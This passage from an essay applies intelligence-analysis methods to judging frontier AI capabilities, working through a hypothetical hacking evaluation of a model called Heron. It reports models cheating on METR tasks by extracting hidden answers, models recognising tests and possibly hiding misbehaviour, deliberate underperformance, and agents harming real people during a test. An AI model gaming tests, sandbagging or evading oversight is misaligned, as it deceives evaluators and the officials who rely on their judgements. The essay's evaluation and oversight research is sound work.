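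These terms protected OpenAI's secrets well and may have made it more willing to give outsiders access. They also left the public knowing little more than that some flaws had existed. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent. In September Altman promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, but evaluators with that access could still be unable to publish what they find.

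A developer loses very little by letting evaluators disclose that information was redacted and whether it matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) made a single statement covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which said that no further redacted information from any of them was important to the report's conclusions unless the report said so. The statement revealed nothing a rival could use, and readers could judge from it how far to rely on the public evidence.

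## Writing an AI capability or risk judgement on partial access

Evaluators have to give officials a judgement they can act on, however much a developer holds back. A hypothetical case shows how a small team might do this. A company is about to start selling a model called Heron, and a national health service wants to know whether to spend money now on protecting its smaller hospitals from hacking by AI. The company has given three outside evaluators two weeks' access to Heron before the launch.

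### The question and the threshold

No test can answer "Is Heron dangerous?", so the team picks a narrower question:

> Can Heron take control of a specified 20-computer test network without human help in at least 5 percent of attempts, using the tools in a paid subscription and up to 100 million tokens per attempt?

Tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, are a common measure of how much work it has done. The team chose a 5 percent success rate because an attacker who tried 20 similar hospitals would then have about a 64 percent chance of getting into at least one. At 1 percent, that chance would be 18 percent.

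The team writes the threshold down before testing so nobody can move it to suit the results. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) similarly advises American defence and intelligence agencies to set acceptable failure rates and baselines in advance.

The team also has to decide in advance what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the longest software tasks, in human working time, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate (METR, 2026). The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

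The Heron team counts an attempt at a hacking test as a success only if the model takes over the network by the permitted routes. It records any attack on the test software as a separate finding, because cheating in a hacking test may itself show hacking skill.

### Where the evidence comes from

The team has five items. The last column gives an estimate of how many times more likely each item is if Heron meets the threshold than if it does not.

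| Item | What it reports | Origin | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's system card | 4 successes in 50 attempts on a similar network, using tools that subscribers won't have | Developer's tests | 2 |
| News story | An "8 percent success rate" | System card | 1 |
| Security newsletter | Success "about one time in twelve" | News story | 1 |
| Security firm's incident report | A criminal with early access used Heron in a break-in but guided it at several points | Victim's records | 1.5 |
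| Team's own trials | No successes in 60 attempts, at up to 10 million tokens each | Team's tests | 0.65 |

The news story and the newsletter add nothing to the system card, although their different wording makes them look like separate findings. Real AI scores spread in the same way. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* gave 97.6 percent. Both figures are the same OpenAI result, rounded differently, but an analyst could mistake them for two measurements that nearly agree.

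Press reports can still contain new information. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models must work out the rules of unfamiliar games, OpenAI announced a score of 99.9 percent, achieved with connecting software adapted to its models. ASCII.jp and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* both reported that the score was 62.7 percent with the test's standard software. A team assessing what subscribers can do needs to know which set-up is closer to the one subscribers have.

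The Heron team starts at 25 percent, or odds of 1 to 3, because the previous model fell well short of the threshold. The system card and the incident report raise the odds to even. If the team had also given the news story and the newsletter a weight of 2 each, it would have reached 80 percent.

The incident report gets little weight partly because it describes one break-in but not how many other attempts failed. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom raise a similar concern about announcements of AI breakthroughs in mathematics, which they call "a numerator without a denominator". They gave five AI models the same 68 unsolved problems and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent and the other four solved none, even though AI companies had recently announced solutions to several famous problems.

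### What 60 failures rule out

If p is Heron's true success rate, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at the usual 95 percent level:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

The table assumes that reading and grading one attempt by hand takes 45 minutes.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Grading time |
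|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 2 working days |
| 60 | 4.9% | 6 working days |
| 100 | 3.0% | 10 working days |
| 300 | 1.0% | 30 working days |

The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. If a filter blocks all 60 harmful requests in a test, it could still let through about one in 20.

Three evaluators with two weeks of access have 30 working days between them, so grading 300 attempts by hand would leave no time to build the network. A program could check whether Heron had taken control, which would make 300 attempts feasible. The team would still have to read every apparent success to check for cheating, and a sample of the failures to make sure that Heron had not refused or run into a broken tool.

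The limits in the table apply only to the network that the team tested. If the team had instead tested 12 networks five times each, and Heron could take over a given network either reliably or not at all, the 60 attempts would provide little more evidence than 12. The highest plausible share of networks that Heron could take over would then be about 22 percent.

How evaluators choose the tasks matters too. By the formula, a model that solved none of the 68 mathematics problems could still have a success rate of about 4 percent on similar problems. But Bloom picked them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty, so the result is much weaker evidence about the 584 he left out.

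### Why a short test can miss an ability

The team gave Heron only a tenth of the tokens a subscriber could, because longer attempts would not have fitted into two weeks. The 60 failures are therefore not strong evidence.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with unusually large token budgets. Increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on a sample of FrontierMath problems by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On 71 hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at the maximum budget of 50 million tokens.

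More tokens barely changed scores on a medical benchmark, and raising the limit on one software benchmark from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points. In hacking, though, a low token limit can hide an ability completely. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, models solved about 8 percent of the hacking tasks only with more than 10 million tokens. In the same research, no model completed a simulated network attack called The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded only failures on it.

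*Frontier Lag* (2026) points out that if a claim about what a model can do leaves out how evaluators tested the model, it is only a claim about "a testing configuration". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests could not rule out a given harmful ability.

The Heron team can roughly quantify this doubt. In 22 of the 60 attempts, Heron reached the token limit while still making progress. The team therefore thinks that if Heron has the ability, there is a 50 percent chance that the low limit hid it. If the limit hid the ability, all 60 attempts were certain to fail. Otherwise, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time would fail all 60 only about 5 percent of the time. Averaging the two cases gives about a 52 percent chance that a model that meets the threshold would fail all 60 attempts.

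A model below the threshold might still have succeeded at least once, so the team puts the chance that such a model would fail all 60 attempts at 80 percent. Dividing 0.52 by 0.80 gives the weight of 0.65 in the table of evidence. That weight lowers the odds from even to 0.65 to 1, a probability of about 40 percent.

| Chance that the test would have hidden the ability | Final probability that Heron meets the threshold |
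|---|---|
| 5% (thorough test) | 10% |
| 20% | 23% |
| 50% (the team's view) | 40% |
| 80% | 50% |

As with the weapons inspections in Iraq, finding nothing is weak evidence if the search would probably have missed what was there. Another 240 attempts at the same limit would take 24 days to grade and barely change the estimate, because the main doubt is about the token limit. Sixty attempts at the full 100 million tokens would take six days to grade and, if all failed, would lower the estimate to about 10 percent. However, they would use ten times as much computing as the first 60, and the developer would have to extend the team's access.

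Evaluators have no agreed standard for when they have tried hard enough. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests making about as much effort as a motivated attacker would, but says that somebody could always improve a model's performance further. The Heron team avoids part of this problem because its question specifies a subscriber's tools and token allowance. The team still can't know whether a subscriber would find better instructions than it did.

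Tests can also overestimate danger. The test network has no staff to notice strange activity and disconnect a computer, as a hospital's staff might. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found it unclear whether chemical and biological evaluations under- or overestimate the risk, partly because they usually test one tool at a time rather than a complete real-world process.

### How quickly a result goes out of date

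FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how quickly an AI result can go out of date. The research group Epoch AI launched it on 11 July 2025 with 50 problems, most of them written by professors and postdoctoral researchers, often after weeks of research. Epoch suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. By September 2026, AI models had solved every problem in the revised set at least once, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026).

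| Date | Leading score | Model | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | About 5% | – | Original |
| January 2026 | 31% | GPT-5.2 Pro | Original |
| March 2026 | 38% | GPT-5.4 Pro | Original |
| June 2026 | 88% | Claude Fable 5 | Revised |
| September 2026 | 97.6% | GPT-6 Astra | Revised |

The January figure comes from The Decoder's article *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and the June figure comes from its article *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

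Part of the jump between March and June came from changes to the test. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 faulty problems and removed seven. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 problems in March. Even if it had missed all 19 faulty problems and would have solved all 12 corrected ones, it would have scored little more than 70 percent on the revised test. Claude Fable 5 scored much higher, so models had clearly improved as well.

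A statement in January that the best AI could solve about a third of these problems was therefore badly out of date by June. A statement about GPT-5.2 Pro alone would have gone out of date more slowly, because a newer model doesn't change what an older one can do. A judgement about Heron also concerns a single model, but it could still become outdated if the developer gave subscribers better tools or users found better ways to direct the model. In June 2026 government agencies warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years", as CyberScoop reported.

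Tests also stop being informative when models get nearly everything right. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which METR estimated could complete 12-hour software tasks half the time. The upper end of the estimate was 60 hours, because the test had too few tasks the model could not do.

No study shows how long a capability judgement should last. The Heron team sets a limit of two months, because the leading FrontierMath score rose by seven points between January and March and by far more over the next three months. The team also lists events that would end the judgement sooner, so that nobody keeps relying on it after a major update.

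### The finished judgement

The team sends the health service this text on 1 December 2026:

> We put the chance that Heron meets the threshold at about 40 percent. Reasonable changes to our assumptions give figures between 23 and 50 percent. Our analytic confidence is low. All 60 of our attempts failed, but we allowed only a tenth of the tokens that a subscriber can use, and 22 attempts reached that limit while still making progress. Sixty attempts at the full allowance would take six days to grade. If they all failed, our estimate would fall to about 10 percent. Three evaluators had ten working days each. We read all 60 of our transcripts, the developer's system card and one incident report. We did not see the developer's internal test records or interview its staff. Our test network had no internet access, which subscribers will have. In nine attempts, Heron wrote in its reasoning that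 it might be in a test. The developer checked this assessment for confidential information and asked for no changes. This judgement expires on 31 January 2027, or earlier if the developer releases a new version, adds tools or raises the token allowance, or if anyone confirms a successful unaided attack.

The range follows *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), which recommends showing uncertainty with a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. The note about internet access matters because security measures can make a test less realistic. After AI agents acted against real people during one of its hacking tests, the UK AI Security Institute tightened controls on internet access (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). That was the right decision, but an agent with restricted access may do worse than one that a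 customer runs with unrestricted internet access.

A 40 percent chance is high enough to justify cheap precautions, such as disconnecting old hospital computers from the internet. Before spending a large sum, the health service could ask the developer to give the team longer access and a larger token allowance.

### Which intelligence practices transfer

Researchers have already applied intelligence methods to AI, mostly to find incidents. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) scores online reports of AI models behaving deceptively and keeps those with at least five points out of nine. To score five, a report needs clear evidence, such as a transcript or screenshot, and innocent explanations must be less plausible than deception. The study then merges reports of the same incident before counting them, so that one source repeated in several reports isn't counted several times.

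RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* combines forecasting methods with American analytic standards, but it was written for intelligence analysts, not AI evaluators. Arguments marked "inference" in the table rest only on similarities between the two jobs.

| Practice | Does it transfer? | Reason | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact question and threshold | Yes | Evaluators can design a test to match the question | Published advice |
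| Tracing shared origins | Yes | News stories and blogs repeat developers' scores | Published use on AI incidents |
| Grading source and report separately | Partly | A developer may be reliable on one subject and have a stake in another | Inference |
| Separating likelihood from confidence | Yes | A short test can produce a precise number from thin evidence | Published, with a different definition |
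| Coverage statement | Yes | Terms of access affect what evaluators can find | Inference, though METR already describes its access |
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | Doubtful | Trials with intelligence analysts found no gain in accuracy | Recommended for AI, but not tested there |
| Averaging separate estimates | Probably | The arithmetic works for any subject | Inference |
| Scoring past judgements | Yes, with a later test | The answer may never emerge by itself | Inference |
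| Inferring an adversary's motives | Poorly | Analysts can't assume that a model has human goals | Experts' opinion |

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest case for borrowing from intelligence and some of the sharpest criticism of it. It draws on interviews with 14 specialists about using public information to detect AI systems that have escaped human control. An experienced investigator called the comparison with human attackers "more restrictive than helpful". Analysts studying a new Russian hacking group can use decades of writing on what Russia wants, but they have no such history for a rogue AI agent. Another investigator thought the comparison was useful if analysts stated which assumptions they were borrowing.

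The objection is strongest when analysts try to predict what a model will choose to do. It matters less for Heron, since counting sources and failed attempts doesn't require a theory of the model's motives. Bollinger and colleagues point out that it also matters less when an AI system works inside a bank or a ministry, because investigators then know its job and what it can access.

They also recommend analysis of competing hypotheses as one of the most important safeguards against analysts' unexamined assumptions. The trials with intelligence analysts make that claim hard to justify, but the Heron team should still list rival explanations for its 60 failures, including a lack of skill, too few tokens, a broken tool and deliberate underperformance.

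Evaluators have to be especially careful with the word "confidence". The National Intelligence University notes that American estimates in the early 2000s, including the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, gave confidence levels without defining them clearly. AI researchers use the word in another sense. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) treat it as the probability that an argument adequately supports its conclusion. They found that an argument with seven parts, all of which had to hold, needed about 99.3 percent confidence in each part to reach 95 percent overall. If the parts are independent, 95 percent confidence in each would give only about 70 percent overall.

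### Where the two jobs differ

The biggest difference is that evaluators can run experiments. An evaluator can raise Heron's token limit and see what changes, whereas an intelligence assessment unit can't rerun a coup under different conditions. When access is limited, a team should therefore run the experiment that addresses its biggest doubt before it spends more time on the wording.

A developer is also in a more awkward position than an allied intelligence agency because it supplies the evidence for a judgement about its own product. In the border example, this would mean relying on the northern army for satellite pictures of its own troops. A developer's interests also conflict. A high hacking score may attract security companies as customers, while a low one may spare it demands for stronger safeguards. Bollinger and colleagues advise treating companies' safety disclosures like any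 other interested party's account of itself.

For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the model's unfiltered reasoning and an extra version of the model. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR said this requirement did not change its conclusions, but it warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

Evaluators can sometimes test whether a developer's involvement has distorted a result. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI used for scoring, along with their solutions. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 percent of the rest. If OpenAI had trained the model on the answers, it should have done better on the problems OpenAI had. The groups were small and the difference was not statistically significant,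 so the check is reassuring but can't rule out a modest advantage.

Evaluators also have to decide how to interpret the behaviour of a model that recognises a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) advises against dismissing bad behaviour on the grounds that the model believed nothing was real, since some models also describe themselves as being in a simulation during real use.

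Good behaviour is harder to interpret. METR wrote that if future models misbehaved much less, it might become more worried, because they could have learned to avoid detection. This is uncomfortably close to the reasoning of American analysts who took the lack of evidence of Iraqi weapons as a sign of concealment. METR largely avoids this problem by specifying that deep access to the developer's internal systems could settle the question. Without that access, neither good nor bad behaviour would count against the suspicion.

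Scoring needs more adaptation than the other practices. A forecast about a border war can be scored once its deadline passes, but nobody may ever find out whether Heron could have taken over the network in 5 percent of attempts. The team could set aside money to repeat a sample of its tests six months later, using the original version of the model, the full token allowance and the best methods known by then. If a later test found the ability, the team would count the original claim as true and score its 40 percent estimate against that outcome. If the later test also failed, the team should mark the outcome "unclear" unless the new test was thorough enough to have found the ability if it existed.
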